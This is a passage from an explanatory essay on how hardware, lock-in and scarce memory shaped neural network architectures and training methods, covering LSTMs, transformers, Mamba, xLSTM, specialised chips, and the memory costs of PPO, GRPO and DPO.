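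Speed had no part in this result. Equal parameters also meant roughly equal arithmetic per token, because each weight in either network is used in about one multiplication and one addition, and attention adds little at that length. The likely explanation is a difference in merit: an LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can access each one. However, the effort on each side was unequal, as the paper credits one person with the LSTM experiments and four with the optimised transformer code.

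Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten architectures, with over 100 models between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. They included no LSTM, but they measured both arithmetic and speed on the same kind of TPU. All models trained for the same number of steps. These are some of the results for the "large" versions:

| Architecture | Arithmetic per forward pass, relative to plain transformer | Training steps per second | Loss |
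|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 100% | 3.6 | 1.61 |
| Evolved Transformer | 144% | 2.1 | 1.62 |
| Universal Transformer | 80% | 1.6 | 1.67 |
| Switch Transformer | 67% | 4.1 | 1.56 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 120% | 3.0 | 1.76 |
| Performer | 96% | 4.4 | 2.16 |

The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, did a fifth less arithmetic than the plain transformer but ran at less than half the speed. A laboratory comparing the two by training time would therefore have seen a much bigger gap than one counting FLOP.

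Poor hardware fit can't explain the Performer's failure. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and it ran 22% faster than the plain transformer. But its loss was higher than that of a transformer with a twelfth as many parameters. It also didn't improve much with size. Its score improved by 2.7% from the "base" to the "large" version, compared with 8.4% for the plain transformer.

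Of the ten models, the plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every size. The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead in the smallest version (2.45 against 2.47, where lower is better) and clearly behind in the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, beat the plain one at the "large" size while using less arithmetic and running faster, though it needed about five times as many parameters. Tay and colleagues used the same recipe for all the models, which made them easier to compare but may have favoured the plain transformer, because other researchers had developed that recipe for transformers.

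Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made the equal-FLOP comparison between LSTMs and transformers directly. They trained small models of both kinds, with between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute, C:

> LSTM loss = 1.9 + b × C^(−β)
>
> transformer loss = 1.9 + a × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, and a, b, α and β come from the data. If α and β were equal, an LSTM would always need the same multiple of the transformer's compute to match it. Gundlach and colleagues found that α was larger, so the multiple grows with the budget, in proportion to C^(1−β/α).

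The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the avoidable part of the loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The multiple was about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, and an extrapolation to 2023 gives 352 for an older style of transformer. By contrast, the changes to the transformer since 2017 that the team tested, such as better activation functions and position encodings, gave less than a tenfold gain in total and did not become more valuable with scale.

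This is the best evidence that the transformer beat the LSTM on merit, and it allows a rough version of the purpose-built chip test. For the LSTM to have lost in 2017 because of the hardware available, a chip designed for it would have had to do about 77 times as many operations per dollar as a chip designed for transformers. Specialised hardware has achieved gains of that size. Yazdanbakhsh cites Anton, a 2008 machine for scientific simulations that ran 500 times faster than commodity hardware, and Google's TPU, which did 30 to 80 times as many neural network operations per watt. But Anton's gain was over general-purpose machines, while an LSTM chip would have to beat another specialised chip. Most of the arithmetic in both networks is multiplication by weight matrices, so although a good design could keep the LSTM's arithmetic units busy, it is hard to see how it could make each multiplication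 77 times cheaper.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact multiples. The experiments were tiny by current standards, and small errors in α and β make a big difference when the curves are extended to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also used a plain single-layer LSTM, which did better than a two-layer one in their tests, and left out all later variants. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, researchers long considered SGD, a simple optimiser, unsuitable for transformers, until the right settings brought it close to the standard choice.

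### Recurrent networks redesigned for GPUs

The defeat of the LSTM doesn't settle the matter for recurrent networks in general. *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, the latter also behind FlashAttention, introduced a recurrent layer with a simpler update rule:

> h(t) = A(t) × h(t−1) + B(t) × x(t)

As before, h is the running summary and x is the token. A and B depend on the token, so the network can choose what to keep. Unlike the classical rule, this one has no nonlinear function f, so two steps combine into one step of the same form:

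> h(2) = A(2)A(1) × h(0) + [A(2)B(1) × x(1) + B(2) × x(2)]

In a parallel scan, a chip combines tokens 1 and 2 while it combines tokens 3 and 4, then combines the results, and so on. One version described in *SSM-RDU* (2025) takes log₂N rounds for N tokens, so 4,096 tokens need 12 rounds instead of 4,096 steps. But it does N × log₂N operations, about 49,000 instead of 4,096. Gu and Dao used a version that needs fewer operations, and kept the running summary in the GPU's fast on-chip memory. *RankMamba* (2024) repeats their report of five times the throughput of similar-sized transformers on long texts.

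The GPU still shaped the method. According to *SF-Mamba* (2026), the GPU function behind Mamba's scan works in groups of 32 threads, so even a very short sequence takes up 32 of them. The mathematics of the scan doesn't require this minimum.

A more serious problem was that the scan is not a matrix multiplication, so it can't use the fastest circuits on a GPU. Mamba-2, which *Transformers are SSMs* (2024) introduced, gets around this by shrinking A to a single number, a. Written out in full, the output for token t is then:

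> y(t) = the sum, over all tokens s up to t, of [a(s+1) × … × a(t)] × [C(t) · B(s)] × x(s)

C is another list of numbers that depends on the token. The computation closely resembles attention, with C as the query, B as the key and x as the value, except that older tokens count for less as the a's multiply. Mamba-2 divides the text into blocks, uses matrix products inside each block, and passes the running summary from one block to the next. *Visual Mamba* (2024) reports that this method runs two to eight times as fast as the first Mamba.

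*Transformers are SSMs* attributes such changes to a major obstacle for new architectures, which is that existing software and training techniques were built around transformers. The paper also presents a rearranged Mamba layer that needs half as many synchronisation points when split across several GPUs.

Hardware clearly shaped Mamba-2's simpler A, but it's less clear that hardware made the design worse. On standard tests, Mamba-2 matched or beat both the original Mamba and openly available transformers, so simplifying A had no obvious downside. But a chip with fast circuits for scans would have removed much of the pressure to simplify A, and nobody knows what researchers would have designed for such a chip.

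The LSTM has had a similar revival. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers in the style of Meta's Llama 2 with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole text in parallel during training. The comparison covers 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. At equal FLOP, xLSTM had lower loss than the transformers across almost five orders of magnitude of compute.

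The paper attributes this mainly to the computation attention requires. Most of its texts were 8,192 tokens long, and xLSTM needs less arithmetic than a transformer to combine information across a text of that length, so the same compute budget allows a larger network. As texts get longer, the best transformer size for a given budget shrinks, while the best xLSTM size hardly changes.

This result is the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found, but the two don't contradict each other, because the studies tested very different recurrent networks at very different scales. Together they suggest that the weakness was in the 2017 LSTM's design, not in recurrence itself. The xLSTM result warrants caution because three of the five researchers are affiliated with NXAI, the company that hosts the project's code, and the shared training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model. The comparison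 also used an older, dense transformer rather than a mixture of experts.

### Hybrid models

Several companies now combine attention and recurrence in the same model. Nvidia, for example, mixes Mamba-2 layers with a few attention layers. The attention layers retain direct access to individual earlier tokens, which is where Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs lacking, while the recurrent layers reduce the computation needed for long texts. By August 2026, researchers were also studying the internal behaviour of such networks, as in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Linear attention is a family of layers, closely related to Mamba-2, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

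Large developers have moved in different directions. In 2025 the team behind Kimi, a Chinese family of models, published Kimi Linear, which it presented as expressive and efficient. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, tried a linear variant and then returned to full attention.

Decisions like these are weak evidence about merit. A company that picks an architecture weighs the quality of the model, the available software and the cost of serving users, and outsiders can't tell from its choice which mattered most. Hybrids show that hardware doesn't always favour attention. When a model writes a long answer, a running summary of fixed size helps because the chip reads less from memory for each new token. As more computing goes into generating text, developers have a reason to bring back a modern form of recurrence on the same GPUs that made the classical form look bad.

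### Why the decisive test is missing

Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out how an idea would have done on different hardware. Chip economics make it harder, because companies pay for new chips when they expect years of demand, and demand for an architecture that has already lost is too uncertain. So losing ideas are the least likely to be tested on chips designed for them, even though those tests would be the most informative.

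*SSM-RDU* comes closer than most work to separating merit from hardware fit. It adapts Mamba's scan to a dataflow chip, on which engineers can rearrange how data passes between the arithmetic units. A full test would also need a transformer on an equally well-adapted chip, with both models trained to the same quality at the same cost.

Without such a test, Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that GPUs made the transformer "the path of least resistance", and that AI needs a mixture of structures because the human brain has one. But we can't infer from differences between brain regions how much a varied network would cost to train or how well it would perform.

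The break-even calculation for modern recurrent networks is very different from the one for the LSTM of 2017. If xLSTM needs fewer FLOP than a transformer to reach the same loss, a chip designed for it would only have to match a transformer chip's cost per operation. This would make the current contest a better candidate for a hardware lottery than the one the LSTM lost, but the result first has to hold up against today's best transformers in experiments by people without a stake in xLSTM. Even then, the GPU might not be the main obstacle, because xLSTM and Mamba-2 can already train in parallel on it. Thinner software support and the money already spent on transformers could explain much of the remaining gap in adoption.

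## Increasing returns and lock-in

A new architecture can perform as well as the transformer with the same number of operations and still fail to spread, because nearly everyone already uses transformers. The fastest software is written for transformers, the most experienced engineers work on them, and chip designers plan for them. Economists call this increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. It can end in lock-in, where adopters keep choosing the leading technology even if they would have preferred another at the start.

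### Arthur's model

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) set out the standard model of this process. According to *W. Brian Arthur* (Santa Fe Institute), four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before a version appeared as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Nobody owns or promotes either of them. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single permanent choice. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each adoption also makes a technology more valuable to whoever comes next. Someone who naturally prefers B compares these two values:

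> value of A = a + r × (number of people using A)
>
> value of B = b + r × (number of people using B)

Here b is larger than a, and r is the gain per adopter. This person chooses A if its value is higher, which means that

> A's lead > (b − a) ÷ r

People who prefer B switch to A once A's lead exceeds their preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. From then on, everyone chooses A, because each new adopter lengthens its lead. The same condition with the letters swapped describes lock-in to B.

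Suppose six people prefer technology A and six prefer B. Before anyone has adopted either, each person values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 5. Each adoption then raises that technology's value by 1. When A leads by 5 adoptions, someone who prefers B is indifferent, and at a lead of 6 the market locks in to A.

| Order of arrival | People using A | People using B |
|---|---|---|
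| The six who prefer A come first | 12 | 0 |
| The six who prefer B come first | 0 | 12 |
| The two kinds alternate | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the seventh person prefers B, but A is now worth 5 + 6 = 11 to them, against 10 for B. The preferences are the same in all three rows, and only the order differs.

When adopters arrive in random order, A's lead rises or falls by one with each adopter, like the winnings in a coin-tossing game, until one technology is ahead by 6. This takes 36 adopters on average if indifferent adopters follow their natural preference. Each technology starts with a 50% chance of getting 6 ahead first, but a lead of 3 raises A's chance to 75%.

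The two groups can differ in size. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a random walk, gives a formula for this case. If 60% of arrivals prefer A, the formula gives A a 92% chance of winning. Lock-in therefore usually favours the technology that more people preferred, so it is weak evidence of whether a field chose badly.

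Lock-in makes a bad choice hard to undo. If A leads by 50, someone who prefers B would still lose 45 by choosing it, so a subsidy of 5 would not change their choice, and the subsidy needed grows with every new adopter. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to work could swing the whole market and drive A out, so a government that wants to keep both technologies in use has very little room for error.

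Arthur's historical examples include the petrol car. In his account, petrol gained a decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than existing steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and their production runs increased its lead. Arthur cites later engineering studies suggesting that steam might have been preferable with equal development, though he urges caution about such claims.

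### Where the returns come from in AI

For AI, the adopters are teams choosing an architecture for their next model, and the preference gap is how much better the rival would suit a team's needs if both were equally popular. In the adoption model, every new adopter adds the same benefit. This assumption fits AI badly because many real benefits level off. If users share the cost of writing a kernel, each user's share falls by 90% of the total cost as the number of users grows from one to ten, but by only another 9% as it grows from ten to a hundred. Arthur notes that when returns level off, two technologies can share a market. Lock-in therefore depends on how large the returns can grow. In the example above, people who prefer B would never switch if popularity could add at most 4 to A's value, because their gap is 5.

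Among the sources of increasing returns, tuned kernels and compilers have the clearest numbers. Barham and Isard measured an eightfold gap between a generated kernel and a tuned one, which would hide almost any realistic advantage of a new architecture in an early trial. However, the roofline limits how far tuning can go, so a rival that gets the same tuning can catch up.

Tuning also saves more compute when a model is popular. Yazdanbakhsh puts the training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at about 1.72 million GPU-hours, so a kernel that made a run of that size 1% faster would save about 17,000 GPU-hours each time someone repeated it. *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (The Next Platform, 2019) reports an estimate of $11 per line for adapting software to a specialised processor. At that price, a million lines would cost $11 million, which a large AI company can easily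 afford but a university group can't. According to the article, teams that have rewritten their code tend not to move back.

Chip design adds a slower feedback loop. A model can change within months, while engineers traditionally design chips for workloads that stay nearly the same for years. Yazdanbakhsh warns that hardware built for the transformers of 2020 may not suit the attention mechanisms or text lengths of 2025. In a post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, he and Jan Wassenberg, both of Google DeepMind, describe how chips favour certain algorithms, which come to dominate, so companies build even more specialised chips for them. Researchers respond by rewriting many kinds of problems as chains of matrix multiplications, as in Mamba-2.

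The argument for this loop is that gains compound when everyone improves the same kind of machine, and that new ideas compete on more equal terms because they all run on similar hardware. But these benefits only extend to ideas that reduce to matrix multiplication.

EPIC, a processor design of the 1990s, shows how strongly existing software can favor established hardware. It relied on the compiler to find instructions that could run at the same time, and its new instruction set disrupted existing software for x86 processors, the standard in personal computers. Yazdanbakhsh attributes EPIC's commercial failure partly to this disruption. But its compilers were also immature and its performance fell short of what was promised, so the case doesn't show that incompatibility alone can defeat a better design.

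Engineers' skills work much like typing skills, the most famous example in this literature. Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts the economist Paul David's explanation of why the QWERTY keyboard succeeded. Typing schools taught touch-typing on QWERTY first, so offices bought QWERTY machines to suit the available typists, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Similarly, an engineer who can spread a transformer over thousands of chips is more useful to most employers than one who can do so for an unusual network. Engineers can take such skills to another company, though. Etched (2026), a start-up that makes AI chips, says that most of its 400-plus employees came from Nvidia, Broadcom, Google's TPU programme and similar organisations.

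Known settings make a large training run less risky. Transformer developers can use published learning rates, remedies for instability, and scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs that predict the loss of a larger one. Developers of a new architecture have to work these out themselves. Arthur describes a choice between new technologies as a choice between lotteries, and here the new architecture has worse odds. Suppose a $100 million transformer run succeeds 95% of the time, a run with the new architecture succeeds 70% of the time, and a failed run has to start again. The transformer then costs about $105 million per success. A run with the new architecture would have to cost about $74 million to match that, so it must be more than 26% cheaper before anyone has a financial reason to choose it.

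These probabilities are invented, but the mechanism is real, and it's especially strong where only long runs are informative, as with Agrusa and colleagues' 4-bit recipes. The economist Robin Cowan modeled this effect in 1991. In his model, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about its merits, so an untried technology stays risky as well as undeveloped.

The last source is the software that serves models to users. It groups requests from many people into batches, decides which chip handles which conversation, and divides memory among the conversations' key-value caches. A recurrent network keeps a running summary instead of a growing cache, so in principle it should be easier to serve, but software built around caches must be changed to handle it. For example, when two users' prompts to a transformer begin with the same document, they can share the cached keys and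 values for that part. To share work in a recurrent network, the software must have saved the running summary at exactly the point where the prompts diverge. A company that already serves transformers at scale has to pay for these changes before it saves anything.

### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that economists had slipped from the modest claim that history matters to the much stronger claim that markets get stuck with bad products. They separate three situations:

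- History decides the outcome, but the outcome is as good as any other.
- The outcome turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- A better and feasible alternative was known, or could have been known, and people still did not take it.

Only the last is a mistake that someone could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare. They build their argument on a variant of Arthur's model in which everyone has the same preferences. These are some of the payoffs:

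| People who have already adopted | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first person chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and so does everyone after that, although B would be worth far more once many people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that this happens only if people can't see the whole table, or if nobody can profit from seeing it. A company that owned B could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, at a cost of 90. B would then be at least as good as an A that nobody had adopted, so the company could start raising its price and earn up to 840 by the hundredth adopter.

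They also dispute the popular story that the VHS video format beat a better rival, Sony's Betamax. Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in 1977 with four hours of recording time against Betamax's two, and outsold it within months. Betamax's large lead did not protect it from a product with an advantage that buyers cared about.

By this test, adopting the transformer in 2017 was not a mistake. LSTMs needed far more compute to reach the same loss, and modern recurrent networks did not exist yet. If one of those newer networks turns out to be better, the years spent on transformers will look regrettable only in hindsight.

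It is harder to say whether the field is making a correctable mistake now. A company that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $100 million a year by switching to an architecture that gives the same quality for 10% less. One year's savings would pay for rewriting about nine million lines of code at $11 each. AI companies are also few and large, unlike the many small adopters in Arthur's model, so one of them could start a switch alone. If the leading companies knew that another architecture had a big advantage, they would probably adopt it before long.

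This argument is weaker for advantages that nobody has confirmed. The owner of B could recover its subsidy, but nobody owns a published architecture in that sense. If a company spends $50 million to prove that an academic design works at scale and publishes the result, its competitors benefit for free. If it keeps the result secret, it can profit, but everyone else still doesn't know that the design works. Puffert replies more generally that in most of the cases that interest historians, people lacked the foresight that Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy requires, and that a technology can lock in before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth.

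Neither side's argument settles whether the alternatives are better. Liebowitz and Margolis are right that lock-in is no evidence of a mistake, but their test also excludes any error that would have been expensive to discover. In AI, discovering that an architecture is better can take a very large training run, so the test would exclude many possible errors. The test is also based on benefits to society as a whole, while a company choosing an architecture mostly considers its own.

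### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, apply the idea of increasing returns to whole classes of chips. For decades, sales of general-purpose processors paid for better ones, which attracted more buyers. Nearly all software ran on these processors and benefited as they improved. As progress slowed, more users had reason to move to specialised chips, which left fewer buyers to pay for improving the general-purpose ones. They expect computing to divide into a "fast lane" of applications with their own chips and a "slow lane" of applications that stay on processors that hardly improve.

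One model calculates how many specialised chips a user must need to justify the cost of designing them, given that a general processor bought later would be faster.

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Chips needed if general processors improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | about 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 times | about 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The first rate is from the peak of Moore's Law, the long period when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. The second is from 2008–2013. A design cost of $80 million comes to about $5,300 per chip when spread over 15,000 chips, and $80 per chip when spread over a million.

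Calculations suit specialised chips if they can run in parallel, follow a regular pattern, access memory little relative to the arithmetic they do, and tolerate low precision. Transformer pretraining meets all four conditions. Thompson and Spanuth expect three kinds of application to miss out on specialised chips: those that would gain little speed, those with too few users, and those whose many small users can't coordinate. Their examples include researchers who do rare calculations and people whose calculations change quickly, and both descriptions fit someone developing a new model architecture. Cloud companies can help by paying for a specialised chip and renting it out, but only if they expect enough customers.

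Thompson and Spanuth treat the GPU as a specialised chip and the CPU as the general one. Within AI, the GPU is now the general chip. Its peak 16-bit speed rose about fourfold from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, or roughly 42% a year. If their model carries over, the 48% column is a closer match than the 8% column for a chip built for a rival architecture. A chip that ran a recurrent network twice as fast as a GPU might then need a market of several hundred thousand units. This is only a rough guide, because the model depends on performance per dollar and the fourfold figure does not account for the change in price.

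### Chips built for transformers

Transformers are popular enough that some chips are designed specifically for them. Etched designed its first chip, Sohu, to run trained models, not to train them. Hardwareluxx's *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip* (2026) describes it as building the transformer's structure directly into silicon. The circuits fix the matrix multiplications and the data paths between them, which removes some of the overhead that a GPU needs for flexibility.

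By mid-2026, Etched hadn't yet proved itself in the market. In June it announced a working chip and more than $1 billion in signed contracts, but customers were still validating its first product. ServerNews' *Etched заключил контракты на поставку чипов для ИИ-инференса* (2026) reported that first shipments were due that summer. The memory maker SK Hynix then invested in the company. Udinmwen's *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (2026) put Etched's value at $10.3 billion. The claims about speed and efficiency come from Etched.

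If such chips become common, they could strengthen lock-in even though they can't train models. A company that expects to serve a model to millions of people will consider the cost of serving it when choosing what to train, so an architecture that runs only on GPUs would start at a disadvantage.

But in its announcement, Etched also lists Mamba among the models its systems already run, and says the systems are designed for "models of all shapes". This seems inconsistent with a chip that can run only transformers. A chip with fixed matrix multiplication may also be able to handle recurrent networks that use matrix products, as Mamba-2 does. Etched may also have made the design more flexible to reach more customers. The announcement gives no separate speed for Mamba, so it doesn't show whether the systems run it efficiently.

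A chip with a single model's weights built into it would take specialisation further. It wouldn't need to fetch the weights from memory, which would remove the main bottleneck in generating text. But its owner would have to recover the design cost before a better model replaced the one on the chip. Such a chip makes most sense for a small, stable model with a huge number of users, and it would do more to keep that model in use than to favour its architecture.

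### How mixture of experts got past lock-in

Mixture-of-experts models show that a method that fits the hardware poorly can still become standard. Using only a few sub-networks, or experts, per token saves arithmetic but makes it harder to keep a chip busy. An H100 needs to process about 345 tokens at once to run a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix at full speed. If a layer has 64 experts and each token goes to 2 of them, each expert receives an average of one token in 32, so the batch must contain about 11,000 tokens. Pretraining batches are large enough, but the experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to be sent between chips. Some experts also receive far more tokens than others, and the rest of the system waits for the busiest one.

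Engineers dealt with these problems one at a time. They wrote kernels that multiply many groups of unequal size together, added training penalties that spread tokens more evenly, and scheduled transfers between chips to overlap with arithmetic. DeepSeek also restricted which servers a token could visit. Chip designers have since worked on these problems too. According to ServerNews, Etched says its chip sustains over 80% of its peak speed on trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models.

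The Switch Transformer's results in Tay and colleagues' comparison suggest that the gain was large enough to justify this work. Unlike capsule networks, a mixture of experts also keeps most of the benefits of the transformer's popularity, because it replaces only the feed-forward layers. Attention, the optimiser, the training data and much of the serving software stay the same.

A small change to Arthur's model captures this. Suppose each person who adopts one technology also gives the other a fraction c of the usual benefit. People who prefer B then switch only when

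> A's lead > (b − a) ÷ (r × (1 − c))

With a gap of 5 and a gain of 1, the threshold is 5 if the technologies share nothing (c = 0), but 25 if c is 0.8. As c approaches 1, lock-in disappears. Arthur noted that thresholds also arise when adopters of one technology affect the value of the other, but he did not pursue that case.

The formula may also explain why recurrent layers came back in hybrid architectures. A hybrid such as Nvidia's keeps some attention layers and does most of its remaining computation in matrix products, so it can use much of the existing software. This kind of lock-in still allows change, but steers it towards designs that share components with the leading architecture. An architecture with a different training procedure or different basic operations would have to offer a much bigger advantage for researchers to give it the same trial.

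### Other chips and cheaper kernels

Nvidia's position at the largest companies is less secure than its software advantage might suggest. Thompson and Spanuth name Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba among the first to invest in their own specialised processors, and Google trains its leading models on its TPUs. These companies run enough chips to keep the design cost per chip low, and they can write the missing software themselves. Google developed the TPU alongside its own framework, TensorFlow, so it did not have to wait for outside programmers to support the chip.

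More competition between chipmakers doesn't necessarily give unusual methods a better chance. Transformers suit TPUs for the same reasons they suit GPUs, so a company can leave Nvidia and remain just as committed to matrix multiplication. Changing suppliers can affect what the company pays for chips and how easily it gets them, but its commitment to matrix multiplication still affects which architectures are practical.

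AI systems that write kernels could weaken one of the strongest sources of increasing returns. Popular architectures now get good kernels because they have enough users to justify the work of scarce experts. If an AI system could write a good kernel for any operation in an afternoon, popularity would matter less. In Arthur's model, this would lower r, the gain per adopter. If kernels accounted for half of that gain, r would fall from 1 to 0.5, and the lead needed for lock-in would double from 5 to 10. In a SIGARCH post, Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg suggest going further by letting AI models propose chip designs and algorithms together.

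Automatic kernel writing could also add to the transformer's lead by making attention faster. An AI system has many more examples of fast attention code to learn from than of fast code for capsules, and companies have more reason to use it on the kernels that account for most of their computing bills. The most relevant measurement is therefore how close such a system can bring an unfamiliar architecture to its roofline, and at what cost, not how much it speeds up code that experts have already tuned. The test would need to cover a full model rather than one operation, because the model's many kernels also have to work well together. Even perfect kernels would leave the other sources of increasing returns in place, including chips designed years ahead and uncertainty about how a new architecture behaves in a large training run.

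## How scarce memory and bandwidth changed training recipes

Developers also change methods when a resource becomes scarcer in the economic sense, meaning that its price rises relative to other resources that can do part of the same job. They then use less of it and more of the others. FlashAttention, for example, recalculates parts of the attention table instead of storing them.

Suppose method X needs 10 units of arithmetic and 10 of memory, and method Y gets the same result with 16 units of arithmetic and 5 of memory. If a unit of arithmetic costs 1 and a unit of memory costs p, then

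> cost of X = 10 + 10p
>
> cost of Y = 16 + 5p

Y is cheaper once p exceeds 1.2. If both prices double, the ranking stays the same and the developer trains less. A general chip shortage therefore has a different effect from a shortage of memory or bandwidth on each chip. A developer that already owns its chips pays no separate price for memory, but it can estimate how much training time another gigabyte would save and use that in place of p.

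### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard algorithm for reinforcement learning after pretraining, uses four networks:

- The policy is the model in training, and it writes the answers.
- The reward model scores each finished answer.
- The value model predicts, at each token, what score the answer will get.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. A penalty for drifting away from it makes it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the reward model.

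The gap between the actual reward and the value model's prediction is called the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, within limits:

> ratio = token's new probability ÷ its probability when the policy wrote it
>
> objective = the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (ratio kept between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, × advantage)

If ε is 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

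Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and GRPO compares them with each other:

> advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

If one of four answers is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The update then works as in PPO. If all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

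Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no new answers during training. It uses a fixed set of answer pairs in which someone has marked the better one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains the derivation. The policy that best balances reward against drift has a known formula, and turning that formula around expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities. The developer can then train on this loss without a reward model:

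> loss = −log σ(β × [change for the better answer − change for the worse answer])

Each "change" is the answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, β sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47 when the better answer's log-probability has risen by 2 and the worse one's has fallen by 3.

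### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a 32-bit master copy and the optimiser's two records. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A 70-billion-parameter network then needs 1,120 gigabytes if it is in training and 140 if it is frozen. If all the networks are the same size, the totals without activations and caches are:

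| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference | 2,520 GB | 32 |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference | 1,400 GB | 18 |
| GRPO with rule-based rewards | Policy | Reference | 1,260 GB | 16 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference | 1,260 GB | 16 |
| GRPO with rule-based rewards, no reference | Policy | None | 1,120 GB | 14 |

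PPO needs exactly twice as much memory as DPO or GRPO with rule-based rewards, whatever the number of bytes per parameter, because it holds two trained networks and two frozen ones instead of one of each. Nearly all of the saving comes from dropping the value model. Replacing the reward model with a program saves only 140 gigabytes, and is possible only for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, a developer can also calculate the reference model's probabilities once, store them and remove that model from memory.

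*DeepSeekMath* gives another argument for GRPO besides saving memory. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that is accurate at every token. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the company's first well-known reasoning model, concedes that PPO can perform comparably when well tuned. Its reasons for preferring GRPO when training large models "with constrained resources" are the tuning PPO needs and the memory and computation its value model uses. This is a clear example of substitution, since the developer itself describes similar quality with fewer resources.

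According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), GRPO replaces a memory bottleneck with a generation bottleneck, because it typically needs at least 64 answers per question to be as stable as PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, but that minimum looks too high, because *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study at Meta, used 16. A developer can also keep the total number of answers constant by using fewer questions per batch, which reduces the variety of questions instead of increasing generation.

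DPO saves even more because it trains on a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports results similar to or better than PPO's with almost no tuning. But the fixed answers can become a weakness as training continues. In an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* compared training on correct answers from the starting model with training on correct answers from the current, partly trained one. The two did about equally well at first, but answers from the current model gave much better results later. Although the experiment used a simpler method than DPO, DPO in its usual form relies on old answers in the same way. A developer who chooses DPO for lack of generation capacity may therefore end up with a worse model.

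### Why generation limits reinforcement learning

Generation takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning, and adding chips only partly helps. Suppose eight H100s share a 70-billion-parameter model. For each new token, they read 140 gigabytes of weights at a combined 26.8 terabytes per second, which takes at least 5.2 milliseconds. An answer of 14,336 tokens, the longest that Khatri and colleagues allowed in most of their runs, takes at least 75 seconds. More groups of eight chips can generate more answers at once, but they can't finish the longest answer any sooner.

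Spreading the model over more chips would raise the combined bandwidth, but the links between chips can then limit speed. Zhao and colleagues calculated the best case for DeepSeek-V3, whose experts sit on different chips. With standard links of 50 gigabytes per second between servers, the model could write at most 67 tokens per second for each answer. With Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second, the maximum would be about 1,200. The same 14,336-token answer would take three and a half minutes with the standard links and 12 seconds with the GB200. Real systems are slower, but the comparison shows how much link speed can affect a training method that depends on long answers.

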